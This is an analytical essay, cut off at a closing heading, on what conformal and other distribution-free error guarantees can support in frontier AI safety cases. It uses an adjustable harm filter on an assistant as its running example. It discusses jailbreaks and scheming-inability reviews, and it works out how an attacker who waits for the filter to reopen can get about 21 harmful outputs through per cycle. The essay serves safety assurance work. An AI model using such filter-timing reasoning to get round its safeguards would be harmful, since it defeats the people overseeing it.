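# What distribution-free guarantees license in an AI safety case

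## What a safety case claims and what the guarantees say

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases in industries where a failure can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Regulations in 1992 extended the duty to produce safety cases to British offshore installations, and the automotive, healthcare and high-rise building sectors also use them. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, now write them too.

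Statisticians have developed methods with a distribution-free guarantee on their error rate, meaning one that holds for every probability distribution of the data. A developer who uses such a method can cite a theorem in a safety case. Whether the theorem supports the case depends on what the case has to establish and which quantity the theorem bounds.

### The parts of a safety case

Many AI safety cases use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. It defines evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results, and an argument as the rule that leads from evidence or smaller claims to the claim they support.

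*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through an example about cyberattacks. The top claim is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two sub-claims support it: the system would not, in any realistic setting, help attackers who use conventional methods, even with its safeguards removed, and it poses no risk of novel attacks. This is an inability argument, since it rests on what the system cannot do. In a control argument, the developer concedes that the system could cause harm and relies on safeguards to prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer also concedes that the system could cause harm, but claims that it can be trusted not to.

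A defeater is a reason to doubt a step of the case. Outside reviewers look for defeaters because a developer arguing for the safety of its own product has an incentive to overlook them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines a case that Google DeepMind published about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. One premise of that case was that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. The reviewers answered with two accidents that involved no stealth. On 1 August 2012, a faulty code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, at a cost of more than 460 million dollars. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company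 CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

That seriously weakens the premise, though the conclusion might still stand on other grounds. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) treats its own list of open defeaters the same way. Each marks a place where the case needs more evidence or argument, but doesn't mean that the case will fail. One entry is that two claims rest on the same proxy evaluation and so support each other less than they appear to.

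### Safety cases at AI developers

The UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024. Its researchers have since published templates and sketches, including a cyber inability argument and a control safety case. Developers have also included safety cases in their own policies. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company prepares a safety case when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, at which it may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. The company can then deploy the model only if the added likelihood of harm has been reduced to "an acceptable level", which the framework does not define numerically.

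In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" against several kinds of catastrophe, and commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. So far it has stated its conclusions about risk in words rather than numbers. In a pilot report for Anthropic, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by its models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. (A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers did not intend.) In August 2026 the company raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

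METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the finding of very low risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists missing quantitative thresholds and a lack of genuinely independent audits among the weaknesses of company frameworks.

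### The sentence a safety case must support

"Low" and "acceptable" leave open how much risk is too much. In the international standard that Feakins and colleagues use, risk is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so a claim about risk has little content until somebody names the harm and bounds its probability. Barrett, Fox and colleagues give a model sentence: the probability that cyber misuse causes harm above X billion dollars, or Y lives, is no more than Z per cent. With a period added, the general form is

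$$P(\text{harm } H \text{ occurs in the coming period} \mid \mathcal{F}_T) \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_T$ is everything known at the time $T$ of the decision. The left-hand side of the inequality is the future risk, and $\varepsilon$ is the most risk the decision-maker will tolerate. The probability that the argument for this inequality is sound is separate from the future risk.

Published safety cases often leave important terms and conditions unspecified. Google DeepMind's case did not define "severe harm", so Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues had to define it before they could review the case. They used losses above one billion dollars, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also found no account of how long the case would stay valid or what would invalidate it. They considered this a fundamental problem because the case relies on the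 models lacking certain abilities that the developer is working to improve.

### A filtered assistant and its record

Suppose an AI assistant's outputs pass through an adjustable filter. In each round, a user sends a request, the assistant drafts an output, and the filter gives the draft a harm score. If the score is below the current threshold, the user receives the draft; otherwise, the system blocks it. The operator can move the threshold between rounds. At the strictest setting, no draft gets through, and the system uses its fallback of refusing or passing the request to a person. A reviewer later labels every released output, and we assume the labels are correct. Each harmful released output counts as an error. Let $e_t = 1$ if round $t$ ended in an error and $e_t = 0$ otherwise.

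Such filters exist. Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes an October 2024 plan for classifiers that update a score while the model generates its output, and the company first deployed models with blocking classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web reported that from then until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on contractors' chats, 133 million in all. A theorem about a filter does not cover traffic that never reaches it, so a safety case needs separate evidence that the filter was on.

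Three quantities describe how safe the assistant is, and people slide easily from one to another.

- The observed error frequency is the share of past rounds that ended in an error, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t$. Anyone with the log can compute it.
- The average conditional risk is $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$, where $p_t = P(e_t = 1 \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1})$ is the probability of an error in round $t$ given everything that happened before that round. It measures the danger that the operator actually ran, and no log contains it.
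- The future risk is the probability, given the whole log and whatever else is known now, of an error in a specified run of coming rounds.

The slide occurs in careful work. In another review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", and added that it would have been less confident had the model not already been public for weeks without a major incident. This inference may well be good, but it requires two steps, from the observed frequency to the average conditional risk and from there to the future risk, and either can fail.

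A log of ten rounds might read 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, which gives an observed error frequency of 0.1. The table gives five histories that could have produced this log. Within each block of ten rounds, the risk per round is constant, whatever happened earlier.

| History | Risk per round, rounds 1–10 | Chance of exactly one error in rounds 1–10 | Risk per round, rounds 11–20 | Chance of at least one error in rounds 11–20 |
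|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild requests throughout | 0.02 | 17% | 0.02 | 18% |
| Mixed requests throughout | 0.10 | 39% | 0.10 | 65% |
| Hostile requests throughout | 0.30 | 12% | 0.30 | 97% |
| Mixed requests, then a new jailbreak | 0.10 | 39% | 0.60 | over 99.9% |
| Mixed requests, then a stricter filter | 0.10 | 39% | 0.001 | 1% |

The operator's risk was fifteen times higher in the hostile history than in the mild one, yet one error in ten rounds would be unremarkable in either. The observed error frequency therefore does not determine the average conditional risk. The three histories with mixed requests have the same average conditional risk, 0.1. After round ten, a jailbreak (a prompt that bypasses the safeguards) spreads among users in one of them, while the operator tightens the filter in another. The chance of an error in the next ten rounds then ranges from 1% to near certainty across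 the three histories, so the average conditional risk does not determine the future risk either.

A longer log helps with the first of these gaps. However the risk moves from round to round, a standard result, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, bounds the distance between the observed frequency and the average conditional risk:

$$P\left(\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2T\varepsilon^2}.$$

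At ten rounds this guarantee is nearly worthless. At 10,000 rounds the two quantities differ by 0.02 or more with probability below one in a thousand. That is reasonably precise for ordinary errors but very coarse for a catastrophe whose tolerable probability might be one in a million. A longer log does not narrow the second gap, because the jailbreak and the stricter filter both arrive after the log ends. Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism of AI safety cases that rely on testing. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout development that lower the chance of harm, not because the test flights did not crash.

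### Exchangeability and the three guarantees

The most common way to connect past cases with the next one is to assume exchangeability. Cases $Z_1, \dots, Z_{n+1}$ are exchangeable if their joint probability is the same in whatever order they come:

$$(Z_1, \dots, Z_{n+1}) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\pi(1)}, \dots, Z_{\pi(n+1)}) \quad \text{for every reordering } \pi .$$

Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes the odds for the next. Requests to the assistant stop being exchangeable once the jailbreak spreads, because a hostile request is then more likely late in the sequence than early. A distribution-free guarantee can hold for every distribution and still require the cases to be exchangeable.

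In the formulas below, $\alpha$ is the operator's target error rate, such as 0.01, and $D_n$ is the calibration data, a set of $n$ labelled past cases that the operator uses to set the threshold.

The marginal guarantee is

$$P(e_{n+1} = 1) \le \alpha .$$

The guarantee limits the probability of an error to at most $\alpha$, averaged over both the calibration data that the operator might have drawn and the next case. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) states it in terms of coverage, which is how often a set of predicted answers contains the true one. An error here is a set that misses the true answer, so an error rate of at most $\alpha$ means coverage of at least $1-\alpha$. Conformal prediction sets its margin of error from a model's mistakes on past cases. It achieves this coverage for exchangeable data even when the model fits badly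 and the number of calibration cases, $n$, is small.

The training-conditional guarantee has one probability inside another:

$$P\big(P(e_{n+1} = 1 \mid D_n) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1 - \delta .$$

Under a training-conditional guarantee, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that the calibration data lead to a filter whose error probability on a new case is at most $\alpha$. A marginal guarantee bounds only the average error probability over calibration sets, and the difference can be large. Suppose that nine calibration sets in ten lead to a filter with an error probability of 5% and the tenth leads to one with 55%. The average is 10%, so a marginal guarantee at 10% holds, but an operator has only one calibration set and a one in ten chance of getting the filter with 55% error. Proofs of the training-conditional guarantee usually assume independent draws from a fixed source, which is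 a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

The pathwise guarantee drops probability altogether:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \le \alpha + \frac{C}{T} \quad \text{for every possible sequence of cases.}$$

The observed error frequency exceeds the target by at most a small amount, which shrinks as the number of rounds grows. This holds for any sequence of requests, even if an adversary picks each one after studying the filter. The constant $C$ in the bound depends only on the settings of the rule that moves the threshold, which tightens the filter after an error and relaxes it otherwise. For prediction sets, the usual theorem also limits how far the error frequency can fall below the target, but a safety case needs only the upper bound.

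This guarantee is the strongest of the three in one respect, since it requires neither independence nor exchangeability. It bounds the observed frequency and, combined with the inequality given earlier, the average conditional risk over a long run. If the operator keeps the rule in force, a similar bound applies to future rounds taken together. But as long as the filter lets anything through, the risk in the next round could be close to 1 without violating the bound, and the claim that a safety case must support may concern that round.

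### Five views and three questions

Researchers and safety engineers draw five different conclusions from these formulas. The first is that a guarantee covers the next case if it resembles the past ones, so the main task is to defend that resemblance. Those who distrust every such assumption prefer a guarantee that limits long-run errors whatever happens. A more sceptical view of the same mathematics is that it only describes the record, because a rule can keep its error frequency on target without containing any information about the danger ahead. The betting view is that we should judge a forecast of risk by letting an opponent bet against it and seeing whether the opponent gets rich. The last view, from the assessment of safety-critical systems, is that a record without failures justifies confidence only in combination with prior grounds for thinking the system safe.

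The disagreement is over three questions. Does good calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, show knowledge of the risk? Do future cases resemble the tested ones when users adapt and the developer keeps changing the model? Is a limit on the average enough when a single failure would be catastrophic?

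## View one: the guarantee covers the next case if it resembles the past

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s, and statisticians such as Emmanuel Candès, Rina Foygel Barber, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Stephen Bates have since extended it. In their view, a bound on the error in the next case requires one assumption about the data, exchangeability, and none about the model. This matters for AI because, as the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues points out, modern machine learning algorithms have mostly been too difficult to analyze directly. A developer who takes this view can treat a neural network as a black box and concentrate on defending exchangeability. Whether exchangeability holds for a deployed AI system is a separate question, and we assume for now that it does.

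### Split conformal prediction

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a doctor who wants to tell patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor wants to give a range, such as 10 to 15 points, that is right for 95% of patients. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of the method, produces such ranges in four steps.

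1. Fit any predictive model to the records of some past patients.
2. Take $n$ other past patients and record how far the model's prediction was from the true outcome for each. These distances are the scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$.
3. Sort the scores and let $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new patient, report the model's prediction plus or minus $\hat q$.

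The proof is short. The new patient's true outcome also has a score, $S_{n+1}$, and the range contains the outcome exactly when $S_{n+1} \le \hat q$. The model does not depend on the calibration patients, so if the patients are exchangeable, the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable too. Leaving ties aside, the new score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, from smallest to largest. It falls among the $k$ smallest with probability $k/(n+1)$, and so

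$$P(S_{n+1} \le \hat q) = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha .$$

With nine calibration patients and $\alpha = 0.1$, for instance, $k$ is 9 and the margin of error is the largest of the nine scores. A tenth patient falls outside the range only if their score is the largest of the ten, which has a probability of one in ten.

This argument doesn't depend on the model's quality, so a bad model only makes the ranges wider. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) note in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that even scores of pure noise would give valid but useless sets. The bound is also tight, because rounding up adds at most $1/(n+1)$ to the coverage, where $n$ is the number of calibration cases. With 1,000 cases and a 10% target error rate, coverage lies between 90% and 90.1%.

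The method can give an informative range only if $\alpha$ is at least $1/(n+1)$. Below that, $k$ exceeds $n$, no recorded score is large enough, and the only valid range is infinite. A developer with 1,000 calibration cases therefore cannot get an informative range at an error rate of one in a million.

### Conformal risk control

The assistant's filter has a threshold to set and no range to report. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to such problems. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on case $i$ when the system runs at strictness $\lambda$. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, must never rise as the system gets stricter, and must be at most $\alpha$ at the strictest setting. The operator chooses the least strict setting $\hat\lambda$ at which

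$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha ,$$

and the theorem is that $E[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)] \le \alpha$.

The added 1 is the largest loss the next case could have. The rule works because an operator who could see the next case would pick the least strict setting at which the average loss over all $n+1$ cases is at most $\alpha$. By exchangeability, the next case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss at that setting is at most $\alpha$. The real operator cannot see the next case and assumes it has the largest possible loss, so the chosen setting is at least as strict. Since a stricter setting never raises the loss, the bound still holds.

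For the filter, the loss is 1 when it releases a harmful draft and 0 otherwise. Suppose a reviewer labels 1,000 drafts, including those the current filter would block. The rule allows at most 99 harmful releases among them at $\alpha = 0.1$, because 99 + 1 is just under a tenth of 1,001, and at most nine at $\alpha = 0.01$.

Angelopoulos, Bates and their co-authors calibrated a model on images of gut polyps to miss 10% of a polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, it missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

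The guarantee requires that a stricter setting never raise the loss. Without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. The share of false statements among those a filter lets through can violate the condition, since a stricter filter may remove a true statement and leave a false one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) handles such losses by splitting the proof into two steps. First, a loss that never rises with strictness makes the choice of setting stable, meaning roughly that adding or removing one case does not affect it in a harmful way. Second, stability implies control of the risk. A developer who can establish stability in another way therefore gets a similar guarantee.

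### The average and the system actually calibrated

Both theorems give marginal guarantees, which average over calibration sets that the operator never drew. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht has criticised marginal guarantees for this. The averaging hides little for split conformal prediction, but it can hide more for other methods.

With independent draws and no ties, the coverage of a system given its calibration data follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Angelopoulos and Bates, who credit the result to Vovk, give its parameters as $n+1-l$ and $l$, where $l$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ this is Beta(901, 100), which has

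$$\text{mean} = \frac{901}{1001} \approx 0.900, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{901 \cdot 100}{1001^2 \cdot 1002}} \approx 0.0095 .$$

Most calibration sets thus give coverage within a percentage point or two of the target. But the system's error probability is above 10% for about 48% of calibration sets, and above 12% for about 2%.

An operator who wants a statement about the one system in use needs a training-conditional guarantee and must choose a confidence level. Vovk proved such a guarantee for split conformal prediction in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). In the form given by Liang and Barber (2025), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, the error probability is at most

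$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration data. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, derives a bound that is much sharper when $\alpha$ is small. The table shows what each gives for 1,000 calibration cases and 95% confidence, next to the exact value from the Beta distribution.

| Upper limit on the error probability | Calibrated at 10% | Calibrated at 1% |
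|---|---|---|
| Bound in Liang and Barber | 13.9% | 4.9% |
| Bound in Duchi | 12.8% | 2.3% |
| Exact value (no ties) | 11.6% | 1.6% |

The operator can also work backwards from the confidence it wants. To be 95% confident that the filter's error probability is at most 10%, it should tolerate 84 harmful releases among the 1,000 calibration drafts, rather than the 99 that the marginal rule tolerates. This rule is only modestly stricter, and it supports a much more useful claim. Under the marginal rule, the operator can say that its procedure yields filters that, on average over calibration sets, make an error on the next case with probability at most 10%. Under the stricter rule, it can say with 95% confidence over the draw of the calibration data that this particular filter's error probability on a new case from the same source is at most 10%.

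Full conformal prediction uses the same data for training and calibration, which gives a better model than the split method but makes the average error rate a weaker guide to the individual system's error rate. In the worst case Liang and Barber describe, with probability about $\alpha$ the calibration data produce a system that almost always errs, and otherwise they produce one that almost never does. The marginal guarantee still holds in this case, and earlier work constructed an example in which full conformal prediction comes close to it. Liang and Barber prove that the problem disappears if the training algorithm is stable, meaning that changing some of the training data barely changes its predictions. However, they also cite a result that no assumption-free test can certify stability with much more power than guessing. The split method is therefore the better choice for a safety case,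 even though it leaves less data for training.

### Why no method can cover each individual input

Suppose that the doctor's ranges do have 95% coverage. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as such patients make up no more than 5% of the total and the ranges are right often enough for everybody else. A 20-year-old patient has reason to want more than this, namely a guarantee that holds given his or her own age, history and symptoms:

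$$P(Y_{n+1} \in \hat C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1} = x) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for almost every } x \text{ and every distribution.}$$

Here $X$ is the input, $Y$ the true answer and $\hat C$ the set of predicted answers. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem that no useful method can satisfy this condition when inputs vary continuously, because any method that does must produce ranges of infinite expected length at almost every $x$. No past patient matches the new one exactly, so without some assumption of smoothness, the data cannot rule out a jump to quite different outcomes at the new patient's $x$.

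The same reasoning applies to the filter. Suppose it often released drafts in response to a prompt unlike any in the calibration data. The same calibration data could have come from a world in which that prompt leads to harm, and in that world the filter would violate the guarantee. For a 1% guarantee on each prompt to hold in every such world, the filter would have to block at least 99% of drafts on practically every prompt, including harmless ones.

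A natural compromise is to demand coverage only for subgroups that make up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. A crude way to get this is to keep the overall error rate at or below $\alpha\delta$. No such subgroup can then have an error rate above $\alpha$, because its errors alone would push the overall rate over the limit. For 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population, the doctor would have to give everyone ranges with 99.5% coverage. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can give substantially shorter ranges.

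The operator can still get a guarantee for groups named in advance by sorting the calibration cases by group and calibrating each group separately. This rules out the situation Angelopoulos and Bates warn about, in which sets have 90% coverage overall because they are always right for 90% of people and never right for the other 10%. But each group needs at least 99 calibration cases of its own for a 1% target, and the operator must be able to recognise the group from the input. Recognising the group is feasible for coding requests or medical questions, but much harder for disguised attacks, which are the most important group to single out in a safety case.

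Weighted coverage generalises the idea. In Duchi's definition, a set-valued prediction $C$ has this property for a class of weight functions $w$ if

$$\left| E\big[w(X)\,(1\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha))\big] \right| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } w \text{ in the class,}$$

where $1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A weight of 1 inside a group and 0 outside it gives back the guarantee for that group. If the class contained all bounded functions and $\epsilon$ were zero, the definition would amount to the impossible guarantee for each input. For weights built linearly from $d$ features of the input, Duchi proves that with high probability the coverage falls short of the target by at most an amount of order

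$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{E[w(X)]} \cdot \frac{d \log n}{n}} .$$

For a group, $E[w(X)]$ is simply its share of the population, so the guarantee is weakest for rare groups.

Developers can also measure how uneven the coverage is. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes metrics for this and uses them to benchmark several conformal methods. Such a measurement belongs in a safety case as evidence, but it is an estimate, so it is weaker than the theorem's guarantee.

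### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, ask how far a new version of an AI agent may depart from an old version that is known to be safe enough. A policy, in this literature, is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each context. The developer starts with a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose expected loss is at most $\alpha$, and an optimised policy $\pi_t$ that nobody has tested. The method deploys a compromise between them,

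$$\pi_t^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_t(a \mid x),\ \beta\, \pi_0(a \mid x)\big),$$

which caps how much more likely than before any action $a$ can become. With a very small $\beta$ the agent behaves like the safe policy, and with a very large one like the optimised policy.

The method can choose $\beta$ because the developer knows both policies' action probabilities, even without knowing how the world will respond to an action. It reweights data from the safe policy to stand in for data from the new one, so an action that the new policy would take twice as often counts double. The method starts with the most cautious value of $\beta$ and raises it as long as the weighted average loss, with a worst-case allowance for the next action, stays at or below $\alpha$.

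A larger $\beta$ does not always mean a larger loss, so Prinster and colleagues need stability in place of the condition on strictness. Their theorem is

$$E[L_t] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha, B - \alpha)\,\epsilon ,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\epsilon$ measures the relative change in $\beta$ when one calibration case replaces another. The extra term can matter. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 14.5%. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are too costly to compute, so in practice the method uses estimates.

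The methods met their targets in the experiments. In the first, a model chose its own training examples from three datasets under a constraint on which examples it could use. The method held violations at the 20% target while the model's test error fell. In the second, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated version of biomolecular design. More than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible without control, but with control the infeasibility rate followed the target, and targets above 60% slightly improved the best designs found. In the third, a related method for filtering medical answers kept the share of false claims at or below the target at every level tested. These targets are tolerated rates of wasted evaluations and false claims, and they are far higher than any rate of serious harm a safety case could accept.

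In their impact statement, Prinster and colleagues contrast the method with a habit of "train, deploy, and pray", and suggest that it would bring machine learning closer to the certification used in aviation and pharmaceuticals. The comparison is fair in that the developer declares a tolerable risk before deployment and must then stay within it, but the theorem does not cover everything that certification covers. Prinster and colleagues write that their guarantees are marginal, which makes them suited to deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population but less informative about a particular action in a particular context. They add that the mix of contexts must stay stable.

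With exact weights, a user of the method may assert: "If the safe policy's expected loss was at most $\alpha$, the expected loss of the next action is at most $\alpha$ plus the stability term, averaged over the data that our earlier policies might have produced and over contexts from the same source." The condition on the safe policy deserves attention in review because the safety case must establish it by other means.

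### CARE

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses both a marginal and a high-probability guarantee. CARE checks a language model's summaries of medical documents. It leaves the summary unchanged and flags two kinds of sentences for a clinician: summary sentences that the source does not support, called hallucinations, and important source sentences that the summary leaves out. A second language model scores the sentences, and calibration determines which scores lead to a flag.

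For hallucinations, CARE uses conformal risk control, with a loss of 1 if a document contains any unflagged hallucination. Omissions are harder because a source sentence has to pass two thresholds, one for importance and one for absence from the summary. Bedi and colleagues therefore fix a list of threshold pairs in advance, ordered roughly from those that flag the most to those that flag the least. They test each pair in turn against the hypothesis that its risk exceeds the target, and stop at the first pair that fails. With 95% confidence, every pair that passed meets the target, so CARE can use the one that leaves clinicians the least to read. If no pair passes, CARE flags the entire source. At a 15% target, this always happens with fewer than 19 calibration documents.

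As a shortcut, they also tried calibrating only the importance threshold and adding the other threshold afterwards. The average share of unflagged omissions then rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, depending on the dataset. A developer who adjusts a system after calibration, even in a way that looks harmless, can lose the guarantee.

When calibrated properly at 15%, CARE met both targets on average over 100 random splits of each of five datasets. Across the datasets, 5.7% to 12.8% of documents contained an unflagged hallucination, and the average share of omissions left unflagged was 2.0% to 10.4%. On the three datasets with long documents, however, CARE had to flag 62% to 72% of the source sentences. In a small trial with three clinicians and 75 reviews, clinicians working alone caught 50.4% of omissions. When they used CARE, either the clinician or CARE caught 79.0%, and reviews took no longer.

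The labels behind these figures come from another language model, GPT-5, so the guarantees cover only what GPT-5 labels as errors. As a check, two clinicians labelled 46 of the documents. CARE had flagged 88% of the sentences they considered hallucinated. But on one dataset, CARE left 6.7% of omissions unflagged according to one clinician's labels, 21.0% according to the other's, and 3.3% according to GPT-5's. These numbers are rough because the sample from that dataset had only 15 documents, but they show that label error can be larger than the whole statistical margin.

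For hallucinations, a hospital using CARE may claim, "On average over calibration sets, the probability that the next document from the same population contains an unflagged hallucinated sentence is at most 15%, by GPT-5's labels." For omissions, it may claim, "With 95% confidence over the draw of the calibration documents, the average share of a document's omissions that we don't flag is at most 15%, by GPT-5's labels." It may not tell a clinician that the flags on a given summary are complete. In the datasets with long documents, 56% to 94% of documents still had at least one omission that CARE did not flag.

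## View two: the guarantee limits long-run errors whatever happens

Exchangeability may fail soon after deployment, because users learn how a filter behaves and developers replace the model behind it. Online conformal prediction adjusts the system after every round and does not assume exchangeability. It offers the pathwise guarantee instead, which limits long-run errors for every possible sequence. People who take this view therefore think the guarantee applies to the future, whatever sequence occurs.

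Gibbs and Candès introduced the method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). They write that it achieves the desired coverage frequency over long intervals "irrespective of the true data generating process".

### Why the errors stay near the target

The simplest version, which the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues presents, adjusts a threshold $q_t$. Every candidate answer has a score between 0 and $B$, with higher scores for answers that fit the model's prediction worse. The prediction set contains all answers with a score of at most $q_t$. Once the operator learns the true answer, the threshold moves:

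$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha).$$

An error is again a set that misses the true answer. With a positive step size $\eta$, a miss raises the threshold by $\eta(1-\alpha)$, which makes later sets larger, and a hit lowers it by $\eta\alpha$. At a 10% target ($\alpha = 0.1$), one miss raises the threshold as much as nine hits lower it.

The proof first shows that the threshold cannot go far outside the range of the scores. When the threshold is at $B$ or above, the set contains every answer, so a miss is impossible and the threshold falls. It can therefore exceed $B$ only through a single upward step from below $B$, which takes it to $B + \eta(1-\alpha)$ at most. When the threshold is below zero, the set is empty, so a miss is certain and the threshold rises. It therefore never falls below $-\eta\alpha$, and it always stays within an interval of length $B + \eta$.

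Now add up the moves over any window of $m$ rounds, starting at round $s$:

$$q_{s+m} - q_s = \eta\left(\sum_{t=s}^{s+m-1} e_t - \alpha m\right).$$

The left-hand side is at most $B+\eta$ in size. Dividing by $\eta$ gives

$$\left|\sum_{t=s}^{s+m-1} e_t - \alpha m\right| \le \frac{B+\eta}{\eta}.$$

The argument doesn't use probability. The scores can come from a different model in every round, so a developer may retrain the system midway without losing the guarantee. Gibbs and Candès's original rule adjusts the nominal error level of a conformal method, while this one adjusts a threshold, but both proofs have the same two steps. Since the proof uses only what happens at the two ends of the scale, it establishes little about the quality of the predictions in between. A rule can even keep long-run errors within such a limit without looking at the data.

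### An error budget for the filter

For the AI assistant, let $q_t$ be the strictness of the filter. Harm scores run from 0 to 1, so $B = 1$. The filter releases a draft only if its score is below $1 - q_t$, so at strictness 1 it releases nothing.

The filter differs from a prediction set at the lax end of the scale. An empty set always misses, whereas a wide-open filter makes no error as long as the requests are harmless. Under the rule as written, the strictness would keep falling throughout a quiet period. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, a run of 100,000 rounds without an error would take it from 0 to $-50$, and about 1,030 harmful outputs in a row could then get through before the filter closed. The operator can prevent this by never letting the strictness fall below 0. The errors may then fall short of $\alpha m$ by any amount, but the upper limit survives, because the floor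 can only make the filter stricter. In any window of $m$ rounds,

$$\text{errors} \le \alpha m + \frac{B+\eta}{\eta} = 0.01\,m + 21 .$$

All 21 errors may come in a row. Each error adds 0.0495 to the filter's strictness, so 20 errors raise it from 0 to 0.99. One more harmful draft can still get through if its harm score is below 0.01, and the filter closes only after that. Its strictness then falls by 0.0005 per round, so it blocks everything for the next 80 rounds and is fully open again after about 2,080. An attacker who waits until then can get another 21 harmful outputs.

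Since the window can start anywhere, it can start tomorrow. Take as the harm $H$ in the model sentence of a safety case the event that more than $0.01m + 21$ harmful outputs occur in the next $m$ rounds. The probability of $H$, given everything known now, is zero. The expected number of errors cannot exceed a limit that holds on every path, so the bound also covers the danger ahead on average:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+m} E[\,p_t \mid \mathcal{F}_T] \le \alpha + \frac{21}{m},$$

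where $p_t$ is the conditional risk in round $t$, as before. This is a statement about future risk, and it requires no argument that future users will resemble past ones. I think it is the best case for this view. The operator can even sharpen the limit by checking the current strictness. If the period starts at 0.9, for example, the slack is 3 errors instead of 21, because the filter has little further to go before it closes.

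The size of the slack is a problem when the target is strict. The table gives the largest number of errors that the bound allows with a step size of 0.05.

| Coming rounds | Target 1% | Target 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 31 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 121 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,021 | 121 |

With $\alpha = 0.0001$ and 10,000 rounds, the target is one error and the bound allows 22. This slack of 21 errors does not shrink with $\alpha$, and it equals a tenth of the errors the target permits only after 2.1 million rounds. A larger step size reduces the slack, to 2 errors at $\eta = 1$, but a single error then almost closes the filter, which takes about 10,000 error-free rounds to reopen. No step size brings the slack below one error, so the bound cannot rule out a single failure and is useful only where averages are what matter.

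### Choosing the step size

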